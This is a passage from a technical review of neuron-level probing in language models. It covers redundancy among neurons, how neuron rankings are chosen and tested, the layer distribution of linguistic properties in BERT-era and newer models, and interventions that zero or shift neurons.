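Although the average stayed stable, accuracy changed on some tasks. In BERT, accuracy rose from 89.8 to 91.6 percent on CCG and from 92.0 to 93.2 percent on semantic tags, probably because the smaller probes overfitted less. It fell from 94.5 to 94.1 percent on chunks and by 1.7 points on a sentence-similarity task.

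Calling the discarded neurons "redundant" overstates their similarity. A distance of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.3, and two neurons with that correlation share only 9 percent of their variance. Groups at this threshold can therefore contain very different neurons. A probe can do without the discarded neurons because the remaining ones jointly cover the same information, even if none of them closely matches a discarded neuron.

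Choosing one neuron per group still seems to work better than choosing at random. For chunks in BERT, a probe using 795 neurons from separate groups scored 0.4 points below the full probe, while the later study's probe using 999 random neurons scored 2.5 points below. The training data differed, but the result is plausible because a random set can contain several neurons from one large group and none from many small ones.

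To locate the redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues examined the groups formed at a stricter threshold of 0.3, which requires neurons to be much more similar. About 95 percent of these groups lay within one layer or in adjacent layers. This is probably partly because each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a neuron's value often resembles the value at the same position one layer earlier. Dalvi and colleagues suggest shrinking models by narrowing their layers rather than removing them.

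### Do newer models show the same pattern?

In a May 2026 study of grammaticality, Wang and colleagues compared selected and random neurons in six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of each sentence to distinguish newspaper and book sentences from damaged copies of those sentences.

The probes were tested on errors of a different kind. The main test, BLiMP, contains pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", and a probe is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. Probes on the best single layer were right on roughly 80 to 88 percent of the pairs, while choosing the sentence to which the language model assigns the higher probability was right on 75 to 80 percent. On pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as an actor winning an award or a battle, the probes did worse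 than this probability method. This suggests that the probes responded to grammar rather than to how likely a sentence was.

The BERT probes were trained and tested on text from the same collections. The grammaticality probes had to generalise much further, and they worked to some extent in languages they were not trained on. The English-trained probe for Gemma-2-9B scored 0.83 on Swedish sentences (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.66 for the model's own probabilities.

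To find small sets of neurons, Wang and colleagues joined the activations of all layers and trained a probe with an L1 penalty. They adjusted the penalty until only 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01 percent of the neurons had nonzero weights. They then trained a new probe on those neurons and compared it with probes on 30 random sets of the same size. The random sets did fairly well, but the selected neurons did better, and their advantage grew as the sets shrank.

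This result in newer models matches that of the retraining test, and the neuron counts are closer to those used for BERT than the percentages suggest. Half a percent is about 160 neurons in the smallest of the six models and 750 in the largest, similar to the sets of 499 and 999 in BERT. At 0.01 percent, only about 4 to 16 neurons remain, far fewer than in the random sets tested on BERT.

Chance can explain why the choice of neurons matters more in small sets. Suppose one neuron in a hundred is highly informative. A random set of 500 contains five of these neurons on average, but a random set of 10 contains none about 90 percent of the time. Selecting neurons by rank can include informative ones in a set of either size.

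Wang and colleagues trained a new probe for every set, so their study doesn't show whether zeroing without retraining would cause the same collapse as in BERT. It also covers only one yes-or-no property, and the pattern may differ in a large model for a task with many labels, such as part-of-speech tagging.

Work on other tasks finds similar redundancy, with exceptions. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) divided the 352,256 hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 2 7B into groups of 64, ordered by importance, and built a probe on each group. Accuracy on six language tasks fell only gradually from the most important groups to the least, and even the least important beat a random baseline. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) studied models that turn a whole text into one vector. Two of them classified texts almost as accurately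 using only the first 8 numbers of the vector, or 0.2 percent of it. An older model, E5-large, lost about 13 points even with 128 numbers. Such cuts hurt search for relevant texts more than classification, but *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites evidence that removing a random half of the numbers does little harm to either task.

Random sets can also be a misleading baseline if the informative neurons are concentrated in certain layers, because a ranking might beat them only by picking the right layers, not the right neurons within those layers. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) controlled for this in a study of hidden units that help detect false answers from language models. It compared each selected set with 250 random sets that had the same number of units in each layer. On trivia questions, the selected units beat the average random set in all three models and at every size from 4 to 256 units.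 In a further comparison, they had no advantage at any size in Qwen, and their advantage in Llama and Mistral disappeared as the sets grew. Wang and colleagues matched their random sets only by size, so some of their selected neurons' advantage may come from the layers those neurons are in.

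## Where do the neurons lie, and how does that differ between models?

Properties that depend less on the rest of the sentence tend to have their top-ranked neurons in lower layers. In BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, most of the neurons for suffixes are in the first two layers, while those for CCG categories are mainly in the last layers. This pattern is clearer in XLNet and RoBERTa than in BERT, where most layers contribute to most tasks. Results from 2025 and 2026 on larger models are less uniform, partly because the studies measure different things.

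### Separate probes and joint probes

Most earlier work on layers trained a separate probe on each layer and compared the accuracies, which measures how well each layer predicts a property by itself. The neuron studies instead train one joint probe on all layers, take its top-ranked neurons, and count how many come from each layer. This count measures which layers a classifier relies on when it can choose among all of them.

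Probing layers separately and probing them jointly can give very different impressions. Suppose layer 1 alone predicts parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy and layer 2 alone with 96 percent. In separate probes, the layers look almost equally good. But if layer 2 mostly repeats layer 1, it adds little to a joint probe, and nearly all the top neurons could come from layer 1.

Transformer-ELMo gave a similar result. Probes trained on each layer separately did best on layer 1, but layers 2 and 3 were almost as good. When Durrani and colleagues trained a joint probe on all the layers together, layer 1 clearly dominated. They consider this the sharper analysis. The joint probe does identify the best layer more clearly, but it doesn't show how good the others are. The scale of the activations also affects any ranking of neurons by probe weight, and neither of the two neuron studies mentions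 putting the layers on a common scale.

Dalvi and colleagues trained separate probes on BERT and XLNet and found that, for some word-level tasks, as many as 11 of BERT's 13 layers (counting the embedding) and 10 of XLNet's could each keep 99 percent of the full probe's accuracy by itself. For parts of speech in BERT, the lowest layer that met this standard was the second above the embedding. Averaged over the four word-level tasks, reaching the lowest such layer required running 5.3 layers of BERT but only 2.5 of XLNet, again counting the embedding.

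The two methods give very different results for CCG in XLNet. Dalvi and colleagues could skip 65 percent of the model's parameters and still meet their standard, which leaves roughly the embedding and two layers. Yet a joint probe takes most of its CCG neurons from the final layer. Both results can be right, since an early layer can be good enough even if the final layer has the most useful neurons. The standard was also fairly easy to meet, because the full CCG probes in that study probably overfitted. Saying that "CCG lies near the top" therefore describes where the best neurons are, and lower layers may contain much of the same information.

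### From suffixes to syntax

The table shows which layers contain most of the top neurons in a joint probe, based on results from Durrani and colleagues and from Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | first two layers | first two layers | first two layers, with some from the rest |
| Parts of speech | most layers | low layers, but not the embedding | low layers, with some from higher ones |
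| Semantic tags | all layers, especially 4 to 7 | low layers, especially layer 1 | low layers above the embedding |
| CCG categories | all layers, especially the last ones | mostly the final layer | mostly the final layer |

Chunking falls between semantic tags and CCG in BERT, with most of its neurons in the middle and higher layers.

Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad suggest that the first layers reassemble words that the tokeniser has split, which would explain why the neurons for suffixes and parts of speech lie in the lower layers. The probe may be able to detect suffixes there even without reassembly, because it reads the last piece of a split word, which often contains the suffix.

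The best CCG neurons plausibly come late because CCG categories depend on the whole sentence, and each layer can add information from other words. Dalvi and colleagues also found that neighbouring layers represent the same words very similarly, except for the last two. Neurons in the final layer may therefore have few near-copies elsewhere, so they don't have to share their weight in a joint probe and can rank higher. But this would help the final layer on every task, and in XLNet the final layer dominates for CCG but not for parts of speech.

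Dependency labelling doesn't fit the order. It took about as large a share of the neurons as CCG, but Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad found those neurons mainly in layers 4 and 5. They tested multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa, and separate BERT-style models for English, German and French. The neurons may be in lower layers because the probe receives both linked words, and their word classes are often enough to identify the relation, as with a determiner and a noun. A CCG probe receives only one word and has to predict everything that word combines with.

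The neurons for a single label can also lie far from those for the rest of its task. The best neurons for foreign words, which have their own part-of-speech tag, were in the last layers of all the models in both studies. Those for adjectives and locations were in BERT's embedding layer and in layer 1 of XLNet and RoBERTa. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad suggest that the model can classify such common words without much context. Foreign words may need more context. For example, "die" can be an English verb or a German article. However, foreign words are rare in English newspapers, so the ranking of their neurons is based on few examples.

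For other labels, such as personal pronouns, plural nouns and one class of events, the best neurons were at different depths in different models. The order from suffixes to syntax describes whole tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict where the neurons for any one label lie.

### BERT spreads its neurons, XLNet concentrates them

BERT and XLNet have the same number of layers and neurons, but XLNet's top neurons for a given task come from fewer layers. The probe's penalties probably don't explain this difference, because the search produced the same penalties for both models on parts of speech, semantic tags and CCG.

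RoBERTa shares BERT's architecture and masked-word task, yet its neurons are distributed more like XLNet's. This weakens the case that the training objective explains the differences between models. BERT and RoBERTa also differ in other ways, including BERT's segment task and RoBERTa's longer training. These studies can't show which difference matters, because they compare finished models that differ in several ways at once.

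XLNet's labels also share fewer neurons than those of the other models, so more of its neurons are specific to one label. This is compatible with Dalvi and colleagues' conclusion that XLNet is more redundant than BERT, because several neurons can be specific to the same label and carry the same information.

Suppose one model has neurons A and B, which are active only on nouns, and C and D, which are active only on verbs. All four are exclusive to one class, but a probe needs only one from each pair. A second model has neuron E, active on nouns and verbs, and neuron F, active on nouns and adjectives. Neither is exclusive, but a probe can distinguish all three classes using just these two neurons, and it needs both.

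XLNet resembles the first model. Random sets of its neurons predict parts of speech almost as well as the top-ranked ones, so other neurons clearly carry this information too.

The evidence that XLNet is *more* redundant than BERT is weaker. On the same tasks, grouping correlated neurons leaves almost the same number in both models, and on word-level tasks slightly fewer of XLNet's layers match the full probe. XLNet shows more redundancy mainly on sentence-level tasks after fine-tuning, where it took 8.1 layers on average to reach the first adequate layer, compared with 11.6 in BERT. Dalvi and colleagues infer that XLNet forms sentence-level concepts earlier and passes them to the layers above.

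Durrani and colleagues hope that exclusive neurons will make a model's behaviour easier to predict, because researchers can isolate the neurons for one phenomenon. Duplication limits this, because a researcher who isolates one neuron learns little about what the model can still do with its duplicate.

### What fine-tuning changes

Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on six GLUE tasks, using the same settings for each model, and then ranked the neurons again. In RoBERTa and XLNet, but not in BERT, more of the top neurons came from lower layers and fewer from higher ones than before fine-tuning. The shift was especially large for chunking in RoBERTa fine-tuned on sentiment (SST-2) and in XLNet fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

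They also trained new probes on the bottom-ranked neurons of each fine-tuned model. The table gives the probes' accuracy on parts of speech using the bottom 5 percent of neurons. The tasks are listed in order of training set size, from 2,490 examples to 392,702.

| Fine-tuned on | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.20 | 91.20 | 93.21 |
| RTE | 93.11 | 87.96 | 90.42 |
| MRPC | 93.13 | 78.83 | 91.11 |
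| STS-B | 93.12 | 88.14 | 85.91 |
| SST-2 | 93.38 | 35.22 | 60.43 |
| QNLI | 93.47 | 10.39 | 84.31 |
| MNLI | 93.03 | 41.13 | 84.85 |

After fine-tuning on QNLI, the accuracy of XLNet's bottom neurons in predicting parts of speech fell from 91.20 to 10.39 percent, while BERT's stayed near 93 percent. The accuracy of XLNet's bottom neurons also fell from 88.80 to 17.84 percent on semantic tags, but only from 92.35 to 79.37 percent on chunks. The top neurons lost little accuracy, dropping from 96.49 to 94.71 percent on parts of speech.

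Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad conclude that fine-tuning makes linguistic information less redundant in XLNet and RoBERTa. In their account, the higher layers specialise in the new task while the lower layers keep the linguistic knowledge. They cite research on neural collapse, in which the late layers of a trained classifier give nearly the same vector to every example of a class. Late layers that did this would lose most of the differences between individual words.

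The lower layers may not have changed much, even though more of the top-ranked neurons are in them after fine-tuning. Suppose layers 3 and 11 both contain good chunking neurons, and fine-tuning overwrites those in layer 11. A new ranking will favour layer 3 even if layer 3 is unchanged. The bottom set also contains different neurons after fine-tuning, because neurons from the overwritten layers drop into it. Its low accuracy may therefore mean that whole layers lost information. It doesn't show that a probe needs fewer neurons than before, since the researchers kept the sets at 5 and 10 percent and did not search for new minimal ones.

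The amount of fine-tuning probably matters too. In XLNet, the three tasks with fewer than 6,000 examples left the bottom neurons at 79 to 88 percent, while the three larger tasks reduced them to between 10 and 41 percent. RoBERTa shows the same division with smaller losses. With identical settings, a larger training set normally means more updates to the model, so the results don't separate the effect of the task from that of longer training. Training set size doesn't explain all of the difference, because MNLI has almost four times as many examples as QNLI but did less damage to XLNet.

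The score of 10.39 percent is also suspiciously low. Even a probe that had learned nothing scored 14.30 percent in the 2018 study, so the probe on XLNet's bottom neurons may have failed to train properly. This could happen if fine-tuning made these neurons' values very small, because the probe would then need large weights to use them, which the penalties discourage. Repeating the test with rescaled activations and weaker penalties would show how much information is gone.

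None of this explains why BERT barely changed. The segment task may have already taught BERT to compare two pieces of text, leaving it less to learn from these GLUE tasks, most of which involve pairs. But BERT was just as stable on SST-2, which uses single sentences. The shared fine-tuning settings may also have changed BERT less than the other two models. Both explanations are guesses until someone varies the pretraining task and the fine-tuning settings separately.

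### Does the order hold in larger models?

Studies of larger models cover parts of speech, phrases and whole sentences, but none repeats the joint-probe measurement from the BERT era.

For parts of speech, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* reports relevant hidden units in all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. The method largely guarantees this result, because in every layer it selects the 100 units for each of four word classes that most often contribute strongly to the model's next-word prediction. A statistical test then removes units that don't favour any class. The number of units that pass is more informative, because the method doesn't fix it in advance. In layer 24, 231 of 246 candidates passed, compared with 89 of 174 in layer 9 and 84 of 150 in layer 31. Units that distinguish word classes were most common in layers 21 to 25.

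A classifier using the selected units in Llama predicted the class of the next word with an average accuracy of 73 percent in the first five layers and 92 percent in the last five. The model still has to work out the next word, so its class should become clearer with depth. This may explain why the pattern looks like the reverse of BERT's, where parts of speech are found in the lower layers.

Even the 73 percent in the early layers is hard to interpret, because the classifier receives a list of the units that contributed most to the predicted word, not the units' activations. Calculating those contributions requires the model's final output, so the results for layer 1 may include information from the top of the network.

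The layers with the most hidden units whose activation repeats with each phrase or sentence differed between models. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* used four-word sentences such as "new plans give hope", each made of two two-word phrases, and treated the words as arriving at four per second. A unit that repeats with every phrase then has a frequency of 2 Hz, and one that repeats with every sentence has a frequency of 1 Hz. Such units were most common in the later layers of the Llama models and GLM-4, the middle layers of GPT-2, and the early layers of Gemma.

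Phrase units and sentence units were common in the same layers. The correlation between their layer profiles ranged from 0.754 in GPT-2 to 0.994 in Gemma 2. If the order from BERT applied here, phrase units should lie in lower layers than sentence units, because recognising a whole sentence takes more context.

However, these profiles depend heavily on how the method selects units. After the first statistical test, the units were spread almost evenly over all layers. The differences appeared only after a second step, which kept units that responded much more strongly to normal sentences than to sentences with shuffled words.

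The method may also misclassify units that respond to parts of speech as units that respond to phrases. In the English sentences, the second and fourth words are nearly always nouns, so the activity of a unit that responds only to nouns would also repeat at the phrase frequency. Shuffling the words removes both patterns, so comparing with shuffled sentences can't separate them. The main layer results come from Chinese sentences, which also have a fixed structure.

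The most relevant evidence on whole sentences comes from Acevedo, Laio and Baroni's *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026). They studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 using about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also made paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the structure.

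The similarity score measures whether sentences have the same neighbours as their partners. If sentence 5 lies closest to sentence 12, for example, the partner of sentence 5 should also lie close to the partner of sentence 12. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens, syntactic similarity was above 0.7 in every layer. Semantic similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only in the last layer. Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma semantic similarity rose earlier and then dipped.

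In DeepSeek-V3, semantics comes after syntax. This doesn't contradict the BERT results, where semantics came first, because both terms have different meanings here. "Syntax" here means a sequence of parts of speech, which is closer to part-of-speech tagging than to CCG, and its presence in the early layers agrees with the BERT results. "Semantics" here means the meaning of a whole sentence, which the BERT-era layer results don't cover, since semantic tags classify single words.

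The comparison also treats each layer separately, like the older probes, and uses entire vectors, so it can't show which layers would supply the top neurons in a joint probe. A high score in the first layers doesn't prove that the model has analysed the sentence by then. Sentences with the same tags have articles and prepositions in the same places, and since English has few of these words, such sentences may already have similar vectors in the embedding.

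Acevedo and colleagues found that information about syntax and meaning is partly separable within a layer. They averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to estimate its meaning, then subtracted that component from the sentence's own vector. This made the vectors of paraphrases much less similar, especially in the central layers, but hardly affected syntactic similarity. Removing the syntactic component also reduced similarity of meaning, so meaning can be removed more cleanly than syntax.

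### Do different languages use the same neurons?

Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad found that in the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, the top neurons for parts of speech and dependency relations come from much the same layers in English, German and French. They found slightly larger differences between separate models for each language, which they attribute to how the models were trained. For instance, the French model had no segment task, and the German one masked whole words instead of word pieces.

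Finding two languages' neurons in similar layers doesn't show that the languages share neurons. English and German, for example, could each have 50 part-of-speech neurons in layer 3 without sharing any. There is more direct evidence of sharing for Spanish and French, which had 70 neurons in common in Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless ranking for grammatical number, but these languages are closely related.

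*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* compares the units that respond to phrases and sentences in Chinese and English across six models. In Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, the proportion of units that respond in both languages grows with depth, although units specific to one language also cluster near the final layer. A version of GPT-2 trained on Chinese text has shared and language-specific units in almost every layer, in roughly equal proportions. Llama 3.1 has the fewest shared units of the six models, possibly because it is less specialised in Chinese.

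The paper does not estimate how much overlap would occur by chance, which matters most where responsive units are common. If 20 percent of a layer's units respond to Chinese and 20 percent to English, 4 percent should respond to both by chance. If only 5 percent respond to each, the expected overlap is 0.25 percent. Some of the growth in shared units towards the later layers of Llama and GLM-4 could therefore come from the larger number of responsive units there.

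## Does the model itself use the top-ranked neurons?

The model uses the top-ranked neurons to some extent. Antverg and Belinkov changed these neurons while multilingual BERT was running and checked which words it then predicted. Setting the neurons to zero had almost no effect, but pushing them towards the average for another grammatical value often changed a word's tense, number or gender while leaving its stem intact. The Gaussian ranking gave the best probe accuracy for small sets of neurons but usually did worst in this test, so neurons can carry information that the model makes little use of.

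### Separating the ranking from the probe

Antverg and Belinkov studied multilingual BERT and XLM-R on nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, case and gender. For each combination of language, attribute and layer (2, 7 or 12), they ranked the layer's 768 neurons in seven ways: with LCA, the Gaussian ranking and Probeless, with the reverse of each, and at random.

Their version of LCA differs slightly from the one used to get the BERT counts. It sorts neurons by their average absolute weight across all labels, because they found that the original adds the same number of neurons for every label, even if one label has ten important neurons and another has two.

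Earlier studies usually ranked the neurons with a probe and then tested the ranking with the same probe. High accuracy could mean that the ranking was good, or that the probe did well with almost any neurons. To tell these apart, Antverg and Belinkov tested all seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, on sets of up to 150 neurons. They found three patterns:

| Pattern | Result | Main cause |
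|---|---|---|
| Standard (almost half of the combinations) | Top neurons beat random ones, and random ones beat those from reversed rankings | The rankings work as intended |
| Gaussian probe ahead | The Gaussian probe does better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe does with its own top neurons | The Gaussian probe memorises words |
| Linear probe ahead | The linear probe does better with random or reversed rankings than the Gaussian probe does with its own top neurons | Few informative neurons have Gaussian activations |

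Most part-of-speech combinations fit the second pattern, because memorising function words helps so much with part of speech. In the third pattern, the Gaussian probe was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most frequent value.

This criticism weakens claims that a property is localised but does not refute them. The rankings find informative neurons, but the number needed depends on the probe as well as the model. A probe that memorises words can reach high accuracy on parts of speech with fewer neurons, which makes the property look more localised than it is. Comparing LCA neuron counts across tasks is safer than comparing LCA counts with Gaussian ones, although memorisation may still help more with parts of speech than with chunks.

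Accuracy also distinguishes rankings less well as the sets of neurons grow. For parts of speech in BERT, Fan and colleagues found that the best ranking beat a random choice by 14 points with 30 neurons but by only 6 with 100. Sajjad and colleagues repeat Antverg and Belinkov's advice to evaluate a ranking with a method that differs in principle from the one that produced it. One such method is to change neurons while the model runs.

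### Setting neurons to zero

Antverg and Belinkov ran these tests only in English, Spanish and French, because their software for analysing the predicted words did not support the other languages in their study. In each sentence, they changed the selected neurons for every word that had the attribute, then ran the rest of the model.

They did not mask any words, so BERT normally predicts the word it has just read. If the model uses the selected neurons for tense, changing them should turn "sleeps" into "slept". They measured two things:

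- **Error rate:** how often the model no longer predicts the original word.
- **Correct lemma, wrong value:** how often it predicts the same word with a different value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" does not.

In most combinations, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. Zeroing more neurons caused errors, but rarely the right kind. Many of the wrong predictions were common words such as "and" or "if", and with 600 to 700 neurons at zero, most were meaningless punctuation. The choice of ranking made no clear difference, and sometimes a reversed ranking worked better than the original.

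This test can miss neurons that matter, because the word is still in the model's input. Half of a layer's neurons may be enough to identify "sleeps" and copy it, even if the model would need the other half to predict a missing verb from its subject.

Grammar may also matter less to a model's output than other information does. According to Sajjad and colleagues, the translation models in Dalvi and colleagues' 2018 study were more sensitive to the top neurons in an unsupervised ranking than to the top neurons for linguistic properties. Many neurons in the unsupervised ranking tracked a word's position, punctuation or conjunctions.

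### Shifting neurons towards another value

Because zeroing was so ineffective, Antverg and Belinkov tried moving the neurons towards the values they have for a different label. To change a word from label *z* to label *z′*, they replaced each selected neuron's value *h* with

*h* + *α*(*q*(*z′*) − *q*(*z*))

where *q*(*z*) is the neuron's average for words with label *z*. The coefficient *α* is largest for the top-ranked neuron and falls to zero at the bottom of the ranking.

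Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.2 on singular nouns and 0.9 on plural ones. With a coefficient of 1, its activation on a typical singular noun moves to 0.9, the plural average. With a coefficient of 8, it moves to 0.2 + 8 × 0.7 = 5.8, far beyond that average. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum coefficients from 1 to 12 and chose 8 as a compromise, because low coefficients changed few words in the intended way and high ones caused more unrelated errors.

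For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking changed 49 percent of the predicted words. About three quarters of these changes, or 37 percent of all predictions, altered only the word's gender, as intended. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero changed 1 percent of the words and never produced the intended change.

The model therefore responds to these neurons in a gender-specific way. The experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on them at their normal values, since small shifts did little. The result agrees with earlier work on translation models described by Sajjad and colleagues, in which researchers changed translations from present to past tense by manipulating neurons that were positive for one tense and negative for the other.

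### Which ranking worked best?

The table shows how often shifting neurons in layer 2 of multilingual BERT changed only the intended attribute, with the number of shifted neurons in parentheses. Antverg and Belinkov took each figure from the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping much.

| Attribute | LCA | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
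| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish tense | 20% (110) | 15% (140) | 27% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |
| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |
| French gender | 17% (80) | 17% (80) | 22% (60) |

Across all three layers, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases and LCA in the other five. The results were closer in XLM-R, where Probeless led in 11 cases, LCA led in eight, and they tied in five. Models trained on a single language were generally easier to change. In a Spanish BERT, for example, shifting 30 neurons in layer 2 changed the grammatical number of 61 percent of the words. Antverg and Belinkov suggest this is because these models are simpler and have smaller vocabularies.

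They conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. However, the test may favour Probeless. The ranking and the shift both depend on the difference between a neuron's averages, so the shift tends to move the top Probeless neurons farthest. This could also explain why Probeless caused more unrelated errors than the other rankings.

The same problem affects the reversed rankings, where shifting the neurons had no effect on the output. The neurons at the bottom of the Probeless ranking have nearly equal averages for both labels, so the shift hardly moves them, and their lack of effect doesn't show that the model ignores them. LCA's advantage over the Gaussian ranking may have a similar cause, since LCA's top neurons overlap more with those of Probeless. Shifting every set by the same total distance would make the comparison fairer.

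### Why zeroing can fail even if the model uses the neurons

The simplest explanation is redundancy, meaning that other neurons carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B both have the value 1 on plural nouns and −1 on singular ones, and later layers add them up, treating a positive total as plural and a negative total as singular. A plural noun has a total of 2. Setting A to zero lowers the total to 1, which is still plural, and giving A its singular value of −1 only lowers it to 0. But a shift with a coefficient of 8 moves A to 1 + 8 × (−2) = −15, which makes the total −14, so the later layers treat the noun as singular.

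Zero can also be an unusual value for the model, just as it can for a trained probe. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure interventions on a scale where +1 is a neuron's original value, −1 is its value on a matching input with the opposite label, and 0 is the midpoint between them. A replacement value *v* has the dose

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / *Δ*

where *m* is the midpoint and *Δ* is the opposite-label value minus the original one.

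If a neuron is −1 on singular nouns and 1 on plural ones, setting it to zero removes the signal because zero is the midpoint. But if the neuron is 4 on singular nouns and 6 on plural ones, setting it to zero gives a dose of −5 for a plural noun and +5 for a singular one, and the neuron looks far more "singular" than it ever normally does. When researchers zero hundreds of neurons, they push some towards singular and others towards plural, and the effects may cancel out or produce nonsense. The shift with a coefficient of 8 is also extreme on this scale, giving a dose of −15 for the top neuron of a typical word.

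No replacement value is neutral in every network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that averages and values borrowed from other inputs can also create combinations of activations that the model has never encountered. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zeroing significantly less damaging than using the average in image networks. But the choice doesn't always matter. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) repeated their experiments on five language models with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

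Another possible reason, suggested by the same study, is that a model uses different neurons for different examples. For tasks such as addition and multiple-choice questions, Li and Subramani selected the 10 percent of feed-forward hidden units with the largest estimated effect on each answer. Units selected for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of those selected for any one example. If grammar works similarly in BERT, a single ranking for all verbs would miss many neurons that matter only for some.

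### Can later layers make up for the loss?

Later parts of a model can also compensate for a missing part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads (separate parts of the attention step) help the model predict "Mary". Removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups too does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

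Models can compensate for a removed component even when they were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the prediction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several model families, although it was incomplete and varied considerably between prompts. Part of the compensation came from the final normalisation step, which rescales whatever remains after the removal.

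Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backup parts don't need to switch on. In their account, some parts constantly work against others, and removing a signal also removes the opposition to it. They model a part's contribution to the correct answer as

*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*

where *own* is its contribution when the signal is absent and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the signal. If *own* is 1 and *γ* is −2, the part contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. It seems to have stepped in, but it has followed the same rule throughout. In four models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 parts they tested responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it.

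Compensation by later layers can't fully explain the results for multilingual BERT, though. Antverg and Belinkov could zero 200 to 300 neurons in layer 12 without effect, and the only part after that layer is the one that turns the vector into a word prediction. Redundancy within the layer is a more likely explanation in that case.

### Removing number from BERT more thoroughly

If redundancy protects the model when neurons are zeroed, removing every copy of the information should do more damage. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues tested this in English BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). They masked the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". Unlike the unmasked test, this requires the model to use the subject's number.

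They trained a linear probe to predict number, then removed the part of each activation vector *r* that lay along the probe's weights *θ*:

*r′* = *r* − (*θ* · *r* / |*θ*|²) *θ*

They repeated this with new probes until none could recover grammatical number. Each step removes one direction, which can combine all 768 neurons, so the method can remove information even when several neurons carry copies of it. The table shows how many directions they removed at the subject noun or at the masked verb, and how far BERT's accuracy fell.

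| Layer | Noun: directions removed | Noun: accuracy lost | Verb: directions removed | Verb: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 27 points | 15 | 1 point |
| 7 | 52 | 9 points | 44 | 0 points |
| 9 | 39 | 0 points | 22 | 9 points |
| 11 | 39 | 0 points | 26 | 33 points |

Removing the same number of random directions from these layers lowered the score by at most one point. BERT therefore uses the information that the probes found, but only at certain layers and positions. A probe can recover a noun's number almost perfectly in every layer, yet erasing it from layer 9 onwards did not affect the verb. By then, the information had already reached the verb's position. Erasing it at the verb in layer 7 did no harm either, presumably because later layers could still get it from the rest of the sentence.

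This illustrates more clearly than the comparison of rankings that a model can encode information without using it, because the probe's accuracy stays high while the effect on the model disappears. But it concerns directions rather than individual neurons, so it doesn't show that BERT relies on the top-ranked neurons.

### Similar interventions in larger models

Later studies have also changed grammatical attributes in much larger models, mostly without ranking individual neurons. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reversed subject-verb agreement in six models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The test sentences paired a subject with a distracting noun of the opposite number, as in "the key to the cabinets".

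In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) report that switching off individual hidden units can also work. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or gender-neutral form, while switching off units associated with the other two forms. Their way of selecting units gave more precise control over gendered wording than two existing methods.

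The result is compatible with the failure of zeroing in multilingual BERT. The prompt already specified the desired form, so masking only had to suppress the alternatives. The units were also inside the feed-forward blocks, where a unit with a value of zero adds nothing to the block's output. Zero has no such fixed meaning for a neuron in a layer's output vector.

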